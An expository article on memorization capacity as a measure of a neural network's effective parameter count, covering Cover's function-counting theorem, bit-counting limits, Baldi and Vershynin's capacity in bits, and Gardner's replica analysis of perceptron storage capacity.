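# Memorization Capacity as a Measure of a Neural Network's Effective Parameter Count

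## What it means for a network to memorize a dataset

The memorization capacity of a neural network is the largest number of data points that it can fit under any labeling, including a random one. Random labels follow no rule, so a network that reproduces them must have stored them. Researchers therefore use memorization capacity to measure a model's size. The usual measure, parameter count, can mislead because some networks can store far less than it suggests and others, at least in theory, far more.

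### Units, layers and weights

A network takes d numbers, such as the brightness of d pixels, and outputs one number. It is built from units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs the total if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the output is usually a plain weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases. The term "weights" generally covers both, and W is their total number.

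A network memorizes, fits or interpolates N labeled points if it returns the required label at every one of them. For example, no straight line passes through the points x = 0, 1 and 2 with labels 0, 1 and 0, but a network with two ReLU units can compute ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), which equals 0, 1 and 0 at those points. This network has seven weights, including an output bias of zero. It returns 0.5 at x = 1.5, but that output is neither right nor wrong because memorization concerns only the given points.

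It also matters that the labels have no pattern. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) notes that a linear model can fit infinitely many points if their labels are a linear function of the inputs. Fitting such labels shows almost nothing about the model's size.

### The linear yardstick

A linear model's memorization capacity equals its number of coefficients, W. The model computes w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Wφ_W(x), where the φ's are fixed functions of the input and only the coefficients change. The φ's can be nonlinear, so a parabola, with φ's equal to 1, x and x², is a linear model with three coefficients.

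Fitting N real-valued targets with such a model means solving N linear equations in W unknowns. If N = W and the equations are independent, exactly one solution exists for any targets. With W + 1 points, the outputs the model can produce form only a W-dimensional subspace of a (W + 1)-dimensional space, and targets drawn at random lie outside it with probability one. For example, a parabola has three parameters and a capacity of three, because one passes through any three points with different x-values but through a fourth only by chance.

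The equations are independent when the points are in general position. For a flat boundary in d dimensions, this means that no hyperplane (a line in the plane, a plane in space) contains more than d of the points. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave a version that also applies to curved φ's, requiring the W vectors (φ₁(x), …, φ_W(x)) to be linearly independent for every choice of W points. Points drawn from a smooth distribution satisfy this with probability one.

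### Why networks depart from it

Some of a network's weights can be redundant. Baldi and Vershynin (2019) note in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks* that the layers collapse into a single linear map if the hidden units apply no activation function. A network with 100 inputs, 100 such hidden units and one output has 10,100 weights, but 100 weights are enough to compute the same function.

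ReLU networks have fewer redundant parameters, but they still have some. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, as does swapping two units in a layer along with their connections. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) quantified the effect of these symmetries by counting how many functions are needed so that every function the network can compute is within distance ε of at least one of them. For W independent parameters, that number should grow like ε^(−W) as ε shrinks. They proved that it grows like ε^(−(W−H)), where H is the number of hidden units, because rescaling removes one degree of freedom per unit. Swapping units divides the count by a fixed factor and doesn't change the exponent.

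In a network with 8 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and no output bias, W is 1,000 and W − H is 900. With 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, rescaling removes only 1,000 of 786,000 parameters. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) showed that the number of useful directions depends on the network's weights, so the reduction can be larger at some settings. If every bias in one layer is very negative, for instance, no signal gets through and nearly all the weights have no effect on the output. A measurement in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2018) suggests that training does not usually end at such settings. In ReLU networks trained on a reduced version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the effective number of parameters was lower than the raw count only by the one parameter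 per unit that rescaling accounts for.

Redundancy of this kind is only a small correction to the parameter count. More surprisingly, some networks can memorize more than their parameter count suggests. Sontag's *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* gives the extreme case of a single unit that computes sin(γx), where γ is its only weight. Take any number of inputs that are rationally independent, meaning that no combination of them with whole-number coefficients equals zero unless every coefficient is zero. Varying γ can bring the outputs arbitrarily close to any list of values between −1 and 1. The outputs can therefore take every possible pattern of signs, so one weight can fit any two-way labeling of these inputs.

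*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) constructs ReLU networks that fit N points using on the order of √N weights, up to logarithmic factors. Some of these weights are very long numbers whose digits encode the data.

That construction requires any two points to be at least a distance δ apart, because the network needs more digits of precision to distinguish points that are closer together. General position doesn't guarantee this separation, since points in general position can almost touch. Nor does separation guarantee general position, since evenly spaced points can all lie on one line. Sontag (1997), in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position'*, proved that for certain classes of smooth models with W parameters, some sets of 2W + 2 points have a labeling that the model cannot produce. This remains true when the points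 are moved slightly, so requiring general position does not rule out such sets. Without separation, the number of parameters these models need to memorize every such dataset therefore grows at least linearly with the number of points. A slightly weaker result holds for piecewise-smooth models, which include ReLU networks.

Separation also limits the number of points. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, note that N is at most (1 + 2/δ)^d for points in a ball of radius 1, because balls of radius δ/2 around the points must not overlap. In a fixed dimension, δ must therefore shrink as N grows, and theorems usually let it shrink at a polynomial rate. If it shrinks exponentially fast, the required number of weights is again proportional to N.

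### Four questions behind one word

"Capacity" can mean the answer to any of four different questions, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing up those answers. A single threshold unit on the plane shows the differences simply. It has three weights and labels points 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other.

One measure of memorization is the largest N for which a model can produce every labeling of some set of N points, where the set can be chosen to suit the model. For a threshold unit with two inputs, this number is three. A line can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but Sontag shows case by case that no set of four points works. If the points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them. If all four lie in a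 row, no line gives them alternating labels. A class of functions shatters a set if it can produce every labeling of that set, and the size of the largest set it can shatter is its VC dimension.

A line in the plane can produce all labelings of every set of two distinct points, but not of every set of three, because it fails when three points lie in a row and only the middle one has a different label. If the points must be in general position, the maximum is three. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) defines memorization capacity as the largest N for which a model can produce all labelings of every set of N points, and its main theorems require only that the points be distinct. This capacity can never exceed the VC dimension, which requires all labelings of only some set of N points. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024)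 and *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026), the term instead refers to the size a model needs to memorize N points, so a smaller figure means a more capable design.

A weaker definition of memorization requires a network to produce almost all labelings of typical, randomly placed points, rather than every one. For example, a line can produce 14 of the 16 labelings of four points in general position, although it can shatter no set of four. For six points, it can produce 32 of 64. A line has three weights, counting the bias, and Cover found that a linear threshold unit can always produce exactly half the labelings when there are two random points per weight. A unit with many weights can produce nearly all labelings when the number of points is somewhat below that threshold, and almost none when it is somewhat above.

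Training may fail to find weights that fit a dataset even when such weights exist. The ReLU network from the start of this section can fit the labels 0, 1, 0. But if training begins with a bias of −5 on both hidden units and incoming weights of 1, both units output 0 at all three points. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. Here, small changes to the hidden units' biases, or to the weights into or out of them, have no effect, so only the output bias changes. Under squared error it settles at 1/3, and the network never fits the data. Other starting points may lead to weights that do.

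To answer this question for real networks, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues train a network on a small random sample. If it reaches 100% training accuracy, they retrain from scratch on a larger sample, and repeat until it fails. The size of the largest sample the network fits is its effective model complexity (EMC). EMC depends on the whole training procedure, including the optimizer and the data, and with random labels it is usually well below W. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey by Hu, Chu and colleagues, uses "effective model complexity" differently, to mean the complexity of a single function with fixed weights. For example, ax² + bx + c with a = 0 has the effective complexity of a straight line.

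### The bit-counting limit

One ceiling applies to all four questions, and it takes only counting to derive. Suppose a computer stores each weight in b bits. A weight then has at most 2^b possible values, and W weights have at most 2^(Wb) joint settings. Each setting gives one function, and each function gives one labeling of the N points. There are 2^N ways to label N points with two labels. To produce them all, the network needs 2^(Wb) ≥ 2^N, which is to say

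Wb ≥ N.

With K possible labels instead of two, the requirement becomes Wb ≥ N·log₂K. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) applies the same kind of argument to facts in language models, treating each fact as a key that the model must map to the correct value among many.

A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 16,000 bits in all, so it can shatter at most 16,000 points with two-way labels. With ten classes the limit is 4,816 points. If each target is an arbitrary 16-bit number, the limit is 1,000 points, one per weight, the same as for a linear model. With two-way labels, requiring the network to produce only most labelings, instead of all of them, barely raises the limit. Each point beyond 16,000 halves the largest share of labelings the network can produce, so at 16,010 points it can produce at most one in 1,024. Random labels are equally likely to be any of the labelings,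 so no training method can fit them with a higher probability than that.

The upper bound of 16,000 falls slightly because different weight settings can compute the same function. If the 1,000 weights form the network with 8 inputs and 100 hidden units, the hidden units can be reordered in 100! ways, about 2^525, without changing the function. This lowers the bound to roughly 15,475. Vardi and colleagues count only nonzero weights and let the connections vary, so their bound also includes the bits that record which two units each weight joins. With up to 1,000 units, that adds about 20 bits per weight and raises the bound from 16,000 to 36,000.

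The inequality also implies that very small networks need very long weights. A network with 1,000 weights needs about 1,000 bits per weight to fit a million arbitrary two-way labels. In Vardi and colleagues' networks, the number of weights and the length of some of those weights both grow roughly as √N. They proved that this length is unavoidable for networks this small, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary computer formats use far fewer bits per weight.

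Having enough bits does not guarantee a fit. By Baldi and Vershynin's bounds, a threshold unit with 30 binary inputs can compute between 2^435 and 2^900 different functions, yet it can shatter at most 31 points. More precise weights would not help. Baldi and Vershynin observe that digits of a weight that leave the input-output function unchanged cannot be detected from the outputs, so even infinitely precise weights store on average at most log₂(number of functions)/W bits each, where W is the number of weights. For this unit, which has 31 weights, that is at most about 29 bits.

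### Load and effective parameter count

Capacities of networks of different sizes are easier to compare per weight. The load, α = N/W, is the number of points per weight. The critical load is the value above which fitting fails. It is 1 for a linear model with real-valued targets and 2 for a large threshold unit with random points and random binary labels. No network with fixed wiring and 16 bits per weight can shatter a set at a load above 16.

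A network's effective parameter count is the number of coefficients in a linear model that can fit at most as many points as the network can. Suppose a network with 1,000 weights can fit random binary labels on at most 600 random points, a critical load of 0.6. A threshold unit with the same limit has 300 weights, so the network's effective count is 300. If the targets were real numbers, the same limit would match a linear model with 600 coefficients. The count means little without knowing which points and labels were used and how the weights were found. For networks like those of Vardi and colleagues, it would be far above the actual number of weights, W, and most of the excess would reflect the number of bits in each weight.

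## Counting the labelings a linear classifier can produce

A threshold unit can produce only some of the 2^N two-way labelings of N points, and a short formula gives exactly how many. Thomas Cover derived a measure of capacity from this number. In *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965), he applied it to hyperplanes and to many kinds of curved boundary.

The formula C(N, d) applies to a unit with d weights and no bias, whose boundary is a hyperplane through the origin. A bias acts as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so a classifier whose boundary can be any line in the plane has d = 3. For boundaries through the origin, general position means that any d of the points, as vectors, are linearly independent.

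### Adding one point

Suppose a unit can produce C(N, d) labelings of N points, and we then add a new point x. Each old labeling extends to two labelings of the N + 1 points if x can take either label, and to one otherwise.

The point x can take either label exactly when some hyperplane that produces the old labeling passes through x. If one does, tilting it slightly can put x on either side without moving the boundary across any other point. Conversely, suppose weights w and w′ both produce the old labeling, but w gives x a 1 and w′ gives it a 0. Every weighted average of w and w′ also produces the old labeling. As the average moves from w to w′, the unit's total at x goes from positive to negative, so for some average the total is zero and the hyperplane passes through x.

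The labelings that extend in two ways are therefore the ones that hyperplanes through x can produce. Forcing a hyperplane to contain x removes one degree of freedom. Projecting the N points along the direction of x, onto a space of d − 1 dimensions, leaves each of them on the same side of any such hyperplane, and the projected points are still in general position. There are C(N, d − 1) of these labelings, which gives the recursion

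C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

A single point can take either label, so C(1, d) = 2 for every d of at least 1. A unit with no weights can't separate anything, so C(N, 0) = 0. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, unrolls the recursion until only single points remain. Each of the N − 1 steps back either keeps the dimension or lowers it by one, and there are (N−1 choose k) ways to lower it k times. The terms with k ≥ d vanish and each of the others contributes 2 per path, so

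C(N, d) = 2 · [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

For four points in the plane and a line with an offset, this gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings. The recursion also shows which two are missing. Let A, B, C and D be the corners of a square, in order. A line can label A, B and C in all eight ways, and in six of them D can take either label. In the other two, A and C share a label and B has the opposite one. D must then agree with A and C, because no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The total is 6 · 2 + 2 = 14. The missing labelings are exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and its negation.

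Each point divides the space of possible weights into those that give it a 1 and those that give it a 0, so N points cut that space with N hyperplanes through the origin. Each resulting region contains the weights for one labeling. Jakob Steiner counted such regions in two and three dimensions in 1826, and Ludwig Schläfli extended the result to any dimension later in the century, according to *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1966). In his 1964 report, Cover credited Winder and several others with applying Schläfli's theorem to linearly separable labelings. Wendel had given the theorem a probabilistic form, in which N random points on a sphere all lie in some hemisphere with probability C(N, d)/2^N. For example, three random points on a circle share a semicircle with probability 6/8.

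### The step at two points per weight

At N = 2d, the formula adds up the first d of the 2d binomial coefficients (2d−1 choose k). The coefficients are symmetric, so the first d make up exactly half of their total, 2^(2d−1). The formula doubles this sum, so a unit of any size d can produce 2^(2d−1) labelings of 2d points in general position, exactly half of the 2^(2d) possible. How quickly this share falls around N = 2d depends on d.

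| Points per weight (N/d) | Share of labelings, d = 4 | Share of labelings, d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 81.3% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 25.4% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 11.3% | 0.07% |

Orhan approximates the binomial coefficients with a bell curve. The share of labelings of N points that a unit with d weights can produce is then close to the probability that a standard normal variable falls below (2d − N)/√N. Most of the drop in this share happens within a few multiples of √(2d) points of N = 2d, and that width shrinks relative to 2d as d grows. With 5,000 weights, a unit can produce about 98% of the labelings of 9,800 points and about 2% of the labelings of 10,200.

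Cover also described the step as a waiting time. A unit receives random points with random labels, one at a time, until no setting of its weights fits them all. The number of points it can fit has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get d tails. Its mean and median are both 2d, and its standard deviation is √(2d). The result confirmed a conjecture by Koford and agreed with experiments that he and Brown had run on threshold units. Cover proposed 2d, or two patterns per adjustable weight, as the natural definition of separating capacity. Elizabeth Gardner later rederived this value by measuring volumes of weights instead of counting labelings.

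By the recursion, C(N, d − 1) of the C(N, d) labelings the unit can produce leave the label of the next point open. In the limit of many weights, this share is 1 up to a load α of 2 points per weight and then falls as 1/(α − 1), reaching a half at three points per weight and a tenth at eleven. Below capacity, then, a unit that fits random labels can almost always still give a new point either label. Cover warned that this concerns random assignments, and he left out the tendency of real categories to form clusters.

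### Twice the number of coefficients

The derivation holds for any boundary that is linear in its coefficients, and Cover used this to extend the count to circles, cones and polynomial surfaces.

A conic in the plane, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola, is the set of points where

a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₁₂x₁x₂ + a₁₁x₁² + a₂₂x₂² = 0.

Replacing each point (x₁, x₂) with the six numbers (1, x₁, x₂, x₁x₂, x₁², x₂²) turns the conic into a hyperplane through the origin in six dimensions. Conics can therefore produce C(N, 6) labelings of N points in general position, which now means that no six points lie on one conic. They can produce every labeling of six such points and half of the 4,096 labelings of twelve, or 2,048. Straight lines can produce only 134 of the labelings of twelve. Conics can produce exclusive-or on the corners of the unit square, with the boundary (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) = 0.

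The capacity of conics is therefore 12, twice their number of coefficients. Circles have four coefficients (for x₁² + x₂², x₁, x₂ and the constant) and a capacity of 8. For images of 784 pixels, a quadratic boundary has 308,505 coefficients and a capacity of 617,010, while a hyperplane with a bias has a capacity of 1,570.

Cover summed this up as a rule that a family of surfaces with d degrees of freedom has a natural separating capacity of 2d, where the degrees of freedom are the coefficients. Classical geometry counts one fewer, because multiplying every coefficient by the same nonzero number does not change the surface. For example, five points determine a conic, but a conic has six coefficients, so its capacity is 12.

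This is the first use of memorization capacity as a parameter count. The calculation also works in reverse, giving the number of effective parameters from the capacity. Adding a seventh coefficient to the conic, one that multiplies 2x₁, gives the classifier seven weights but no new curves. Its capacity is still 12, and half of that is 6, the number of independent coefficients. For a classifier of this kind, one can in principle find the effective parameter count without seeing the formula, by labeling random points at random and halving the number of points at which half of the labelings become impossible.

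### Points that are not in general position

When points are not in general position, Cover's formula gives only an upper limit. A line can cut a row of points in at most one place, so it can produce only 8 labelings of four points in a row, instead of 14. It can produce 2N labelings of N points in a row, so its capacity drops from 6 to 4. The corners of a cube are not in general position either, because each face puts four of them in one plane. A threshold unit with three binary inputs can therefore produce only 104 labelings, while the formula gives C(8, 4) = 128 for eight points in three dimensions with a bias.

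Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, bounded the count for any arrangement in terms of r, the dimension of the space that the points span, and s, the largest number such that every s of the points are linearly independent. If s and r are equal and positive, the count is exactly C(N, s), which covers the conic with a redundant coefficient. If s is positive but smaller than r, the count lies strictly between C(N, s) and C(N, r). For the corners of the cube, s = 3 and r = 4, and the count of 104 lies between 58 and 128.

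The bounds can be far apart. Suppose N points are spread over the two axes of the plane and the boundary must pass through the origin. The sign of one weight determines the label of every point on the horizontal axis, and the sign of the other does the same for the vertical axis. Only four labelings are possible, however large N is, while C(N, 2) is 2N.

Häberle and Bölcskei then studied the capacity of a linear classifier on data confined to a low-dimensional set. They split the set into pieces so that every part of a piece that isn't negligibly small spans as many dimensions as the whole piece. The capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. The piece that spans the fewest dimensions determines the capacity because a random dataset has some chance of falling entirely inside it. If one piece of a collection of 784-pixel images spanned only 50 dimensions, a unit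 with 784 weights and no bias would have a capacity of 100 instead of 1,568.

Capacity depends on the dimension of the space the data span, which can exceed the dimension of the data themselves. A circle around the origin is a one-dimensional curve, but its curvature makes it span the plane, so a linear classifier can use both of its weights and the capacity is 4. A straight line through the origin spans only one dimension, so its capacity is 2.

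Half of a linear classifier's capacity is the number of weights it can use on a particular kind of data, so the same classifier has different effective parameter counts on different data. Theorists have been slow to deal with this. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020) noted in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data* that Cover's approach had proved hard to extend. The 2026 result covers a broad class of low-dimensional sets, but it still concerns arbitrary labels, while real labels usually follow the structure of the data.

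### Networks with more than one layer

Cover (1965), in *Notes on Classification Capacities*, worked out capacities for single threshold units and for small networks of them in low dimensions, and discussed bounds for the rest. This did not lead to an exact formula for networks, because the derivation relies on averaging weight settings. The average of two settings that fit some labels also fits them for a single unit, but may not for a network with a hidden layer. For example, swapping two hidden units gives an equivalent network, but averaging it with the original gives both units the same weights, so they act as a single unit.

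As a result, the count no longer depends only on N and the size of the network. Vershynin (2020), in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations*, quotes Mitchison and Durbin's 1989 remark that the capacity of a multilayer network can vary between sets of inputs even when they are in general position. Kowalczyk, in *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks*, showed that this variation is limited, because the count stays the same when the points move without leaving general position, and the arrangements in general position form finitely many classes connected by such moves.

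Kowalczyk found the exact number of labelings that a network with a first hidden layer of h threshold units can produce on N points along the curve (t, t², …, t^d), which is a parabola for d = 2. A hyperplane meets this curve at most d times, because a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. The h units therefore cut the curve in at most dh places, and the network's output can change only at a cut, whatever the later layers do. A labeling that changes k times along the curve needs k cuts, and there are 2 · (N−1 choose k) such labelings. Kowalczyk proved that the network can produce every labeling with at most dh changes, so the count is Cover's formula with dh + 1 in place of d.

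With two inputs and two hidden units, dh is 4. On six points along a parabola, the network can produce 62 of the 64 labelings, and the two it cannot produce alternate from each point to the next. On ten points, it can produce exactly half of the labelings.

Random points fall into this class with a probability above zero. Cover's capacity requires the network to produce half of the labelings with probability one, so no network whose first hidden layer has h threshold units can have a capacity above 2(dh + 1), however many layers follow. For 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units, the ceiling is 10,002 points for 5,101 weights, or 1.96 per weight. Earlier results guarantee at least dh + 1 points, here 5,001. If we count two points per weight, as for a single unit, a threshold network with one hidden layer has an effective parameter count between roughly half its number of weights and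 all of them.

This limit comes from one kind of arrangement of points, though, and Kowalczyk suspected that it is unusually difficult. Large networks can shatter some sets of many more than 2(dh + 1) points, which a single unit can never do.

### Counting functions instead of labelings

Baldi and Vershynin avoid dependence on the choice of points by always using all 2^d binary inputs. They define an architecture's capacity, in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions it can compute on those inputs as its weights vary. A single unit with two binary inputs can compute 14 functions, so its capacity is log₂14, or about 3.8 bits.

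For a fully connected network of threshold units, let n₀ = d be the number of inputs and n₁, …, n_L the sizes of the layers that follow, ending with the output layer. The capacity is approximately

n₀·n₀·n₁ + min(n₀, n₁)·n₁·n₂ + … + min(n₀, …, n_(L−1))·n_(L−1)·n_L.

Each term is the number of weights between two layers, multiplied by the size of the narrowest layer up to that point.

A network's capacity is at most the sum of its units' capacities, because it can't compute more functions than there are combinations of functions its units can compute. By Cover's count, a unit with n ≥ 4 inputs has a capacity of at most n · log₂M bits when it receives M different input patterns. If an earlier layer has only m units, at most 2^m patterns can get past it, so log₂M is at most m.

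The lower bound is harder to prove, because different settings of the hidden units might produce the same overall function. For one hidden layer of m units, Baldi and Vershynin solved this by reserving log₂m of the inputs as an address. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the address takes only 10 inputs. Each hidden unit responds only to its own address and computes a threshold function of the remaining inputs, and the output unit passes on the active unit's value. The network's output at each address therefore reveals the function of the corresponding hidden unit, so different choices of these functions always give different networks. For one hidden layer, the leading term, d²m, becomes exact as the network grows. Deeper networks need a more complicated proof, which shows only that the capacity is at least some fixed fraction of the sum, provided that layers are not too narrow.

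A network with 1,000 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and one output has 1,001,000 weights, leaving out biases. The sum is 1,001,000,000 bits, or 1,000 per weight. Adding a layer of 300 units between the inputs and the 1,000 units reduces the sum to 300,000,000 + 90,000,000 + 300,000 = 390,300,000 bits for 601,000 weights, or about 649 per weight. The average falls because every weight after the narrow layer counts for 300 bits instead of 1,000. Dividing the sum by 1,000 gives an effective count of 390,300 weights, the number a network without a bottleneck would need for the same sum. Because the constant is unknown, this figure is more useful for comparing designs than as an absolute size.

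By the same formula, the capacity falls with the square of the number of layers when a fixed number of units is split evenly among them. With a fixed number of weights W, depth makes little difference as long as no hidden layer is narrower than the input dimension d, since the capacity is then about d·W. Baldi and Vershynin argue that deep networks compute fewer functions but more interesting ones, and that this partly explains why they tend not to overfit.

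A thousand bits per weight is consistent with Cover's two points per weight because the two figures apply to different numbers of points. At N = 2d, a single unit can produce 2^(2d−1) labelings, which is just under two bits per weight. As N increases, the bits per weight grow slowly, roughly as log₂(N/d), and reach about d on all 2^d binary inputs. On that many points, the unit can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible labelings, so nearly all of this capacity is useless for fitting random labels.

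A network that can compute all 2^N functions on a set of N points can memorize any labels for those points, so counting the functions it computes there would show whether it can. Baldi and Vershynin derived bounds on this count for restricted sets of inputs, but Vershynin notes that these bounds are not tight enough to establish memorization.

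## The capacity of a perceptron for random patterns

Cover's formula counts labelings without describing the weights that produce them, and it does not apply when the weights are restricted, for example to +1 and −1. In 1987 and 1988, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner instead fixed the points and their labels and calculated the fraction of all possible weight settings that fits them. This fraction shrinks as the number of points grows, and the capacity is the load at which it vanishes.

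Gardner asked how many patterns the best possible learning rule could store in a model of memory where every neuron is a threshold unit, or perceptron, that receives the outputs of all the others. Such a network stores a pattern if each neuron reproduces its own value when the others hold theirs, so each neuron has its own set of labeled points to fit. Earlier work had measured the capacity of particular rules. Hebb's rule, which strengthens the weight between neurons that agree, stores only about 0.14 random patterns per neuron, according to *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (Krauth and Mézard, 1989).

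### The volume of weights that fit

Consider a perceptron with W weights and no bias, so that d = W. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no label, so we can fix the length of the weight vector w at √W. The possible weights then form a sphere. The coordinates of each point x are random with mean 0 and variance 1, and each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability (−1 takes the place of 0 here). The stability of a point is

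y · (w·x)/√W.

A pattern's stability is positive if the perceptron labels the pattern correctly, and its size is the pattern's distance from the boundary. Gardner required every stability to be at least κ, called the margin. With κ = 0, the labels only have to be correct.

The Gardner volume V is the fraction of the sphere on which all N stabilities are at least κ. It depends on the random points and labels, and its average over datasets is misleading. For κ = 0, any fixed weight vector matches each random label with probability 1/2, so the average of V is exactly 2^(−N) at every load. The average stays positive even when almost no dataset has a solution, because a few datasets have large volumes.

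Gardner averaged the logarithm of V instead. In *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), Lucibello and Malatesta explain that V is a product of many random factors, so its logarithm is a sum, which stays close to its average in large systems. Averaging the logarithm therefore gives the typical volume, which can be much smaller than the average volume. At a load of 0.85, the typical volume is about 2^(−W), by Krauth and Mézard's reading of Gardner's result, while the average volume is 2^(−0.85W). With 100 weights, the typical volume is about 33,000 times smaller than the average.

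The average of a logarithm is hard to calculate, but averages of V, V², V³ and so on are easier. V^n is the probability that n weight vectors, chosen independently, all fit the same dataset. Physicists call these copies replicas. The replica trick uses the identity

average of ln V = limit, as n → 0, of (average of V^n − 1)/n.

Gardner worked out the right-hand side for whole numbers n and then let n go to 0 in the resulting formula. This last step has no general justification, so her calculation was not yet a proof.

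Averaging over the data leaves a formula that involves the replicas only through their overlaps. The overlap of two weight vectors is q = (w₁·w₂)/W, the cosine of the angle between them. Gardner assumed that all pairs of replicas have the same overlap, an assumption known as replica symmetry. The average of ln V, divided by W, is then the minimum over q of

α · E[ln H((u√q + κ)/√(1−q))] + ½ · q/(1−q) + ½ · ln(1−q).

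Here u is a standard normal variable, E is the average over it, and H(x) is the probability that another standard normal variable exceeds x. The first term comes from the requirement to fit the points, and the other two depend only on the geometry of the sphere. The q at the minimum is the typical overlap of two solutions. Without any points it is 0, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. It rises steadily with the load, as Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity*. At capacity it reaches 1, where the solutions have shrunk to a single point.

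The capacity follows from what the formula does near q = 1. For large positive x, ln H(x) is close to −x²/2, and for large negative x it is close to 0. The terms that grow fastest as q approaches 1 therefore combine into

(1 − α·I(κ)) / (2(1−q)),

where I(κ) is the average of (u + κ)², counting only values of u above −κ. If α·I(κ) is below 1, this expression rises without limit as q approaches 1, so the minimum lies at some smaller q and the solutions fill a positive volume. If α·I(κ) is above 1, the expression falls without limit and no volume remains. The critical load is where α·I(κ) equals 1:

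1/α_c(κ) = ∫ from −κ to ∞ of (t + κ)² · e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) dt.

### What a margin costs

With κ = 0 the integral covers half of the bell curve. The average of t² over the whole curve is 1, so the integral is ½ and the capacity is 2, the value Cover derived geometrically. With κ = 1 the integral is 2 × 0.8413 + 0.2420 = 1.9247, and the capacity is about 0.52.

If we chose the weights without looking at a particular point, that point's stability would be a standard normal variable, −t, and it would fall short of the margin by t + κ whenever t is above −κ. The integral in the formula is the average squared shortfall per point. At capacity, the squared shortfalls of all N points add up to W, the number of weights. A larger margin increases each point's shortfall, so the weights can correct fewer points.

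| Margin κ | Capacity per weight | Points for 1,000 weights | Weights needed for that many points at κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 961 | 481 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 520 | 260 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 200 | 100 |

In return, a margin protects the stored labels from noise. If the inputs and weights are all +1 or −1, flipping one input changes a stability by 2/√W, so a point with margin κ keeps its label if fewer than κ√W/2 inputs flip. For 10,000 weights and κ = 1, that limit is 50 flips. A perceptron that must tolerate this much noise has about a quarter as many effective parameters as one that only has to classify the exact points correctly.

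Shcherbina and Tirozzi (2003), in *Rigorous solution of the Gardner problem*, proved Gardner's formula for the volume at every load and for margins of zero or more. The solutions form a single convex region, because any average of weight vectors that fit the points also fits them. Shcherbina and Tirozzi used the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a classical result about slices of convex bodies, to show that the weights of a randomly chosen solution are almost uncorrelated, which justifies Gardner's use of a single overlap.

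Shcherbina and Tirozzi next replaced each pass-or-fail condition with a smooth penalty and derived the equation for q by the cavity method, which compares a large system with a slightly smaller copy of itself. To their surprise, removing the smoothing afterwards was the hardest technical step. They also had to handle datasets with no solution, such as those that contain the same point twice with opposite labels, because the logarithm of a zero volume is infinite. They imposed a minimum value on V and showed that this does not affect the limit.

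Convexity also has a practical benefit. Mézard noted in *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) that good algorithms can reach the limit of two points per weight. Neither benefit holds for weights that can take only a few values.

### Weights of +1 and −1

If every weight must be +1 or −1, the model is called the binary or Ising perceptron. It has only 2^W possible weight vectors, which are the corners of a cube inscribed in Gardner's sphere, and V becomes the fraction of corners that fit the patterns. Each weight holds one bit, so by the bit-counting limit the capacity cannot exceed 1.

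Gardner and Derrida applied the replica method to this model in 1988 and looked for the load at which the overlap reaches 1. They got 4/π, or about 1.27, which exceeds the upper bound. They knew that replica symmetry had to fail before that point, but did not have the correct value. Krauth and Mézard noticed that the logarithm of the typical number of solutions, which the replica formula also gives, becomes negative above a load of about 0.83. This is impossible, because a number of solutions cannot lie between zero and one. They proposed that solutions stop existing at exactly the load where the logarithm reaches zero.

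Typical solutions converge as the load approaches capacity in Gardner's original model, but not in the binary one. At a load of 0.83, two typical solutions of the binary model still have an overlap of about 0.56, so they agree on 78% of their weights. Krauth and Mézard derived a modified formula in which two replicas are either identical or have this intermediate overlap, and it gave the same capacity with no negative counts.

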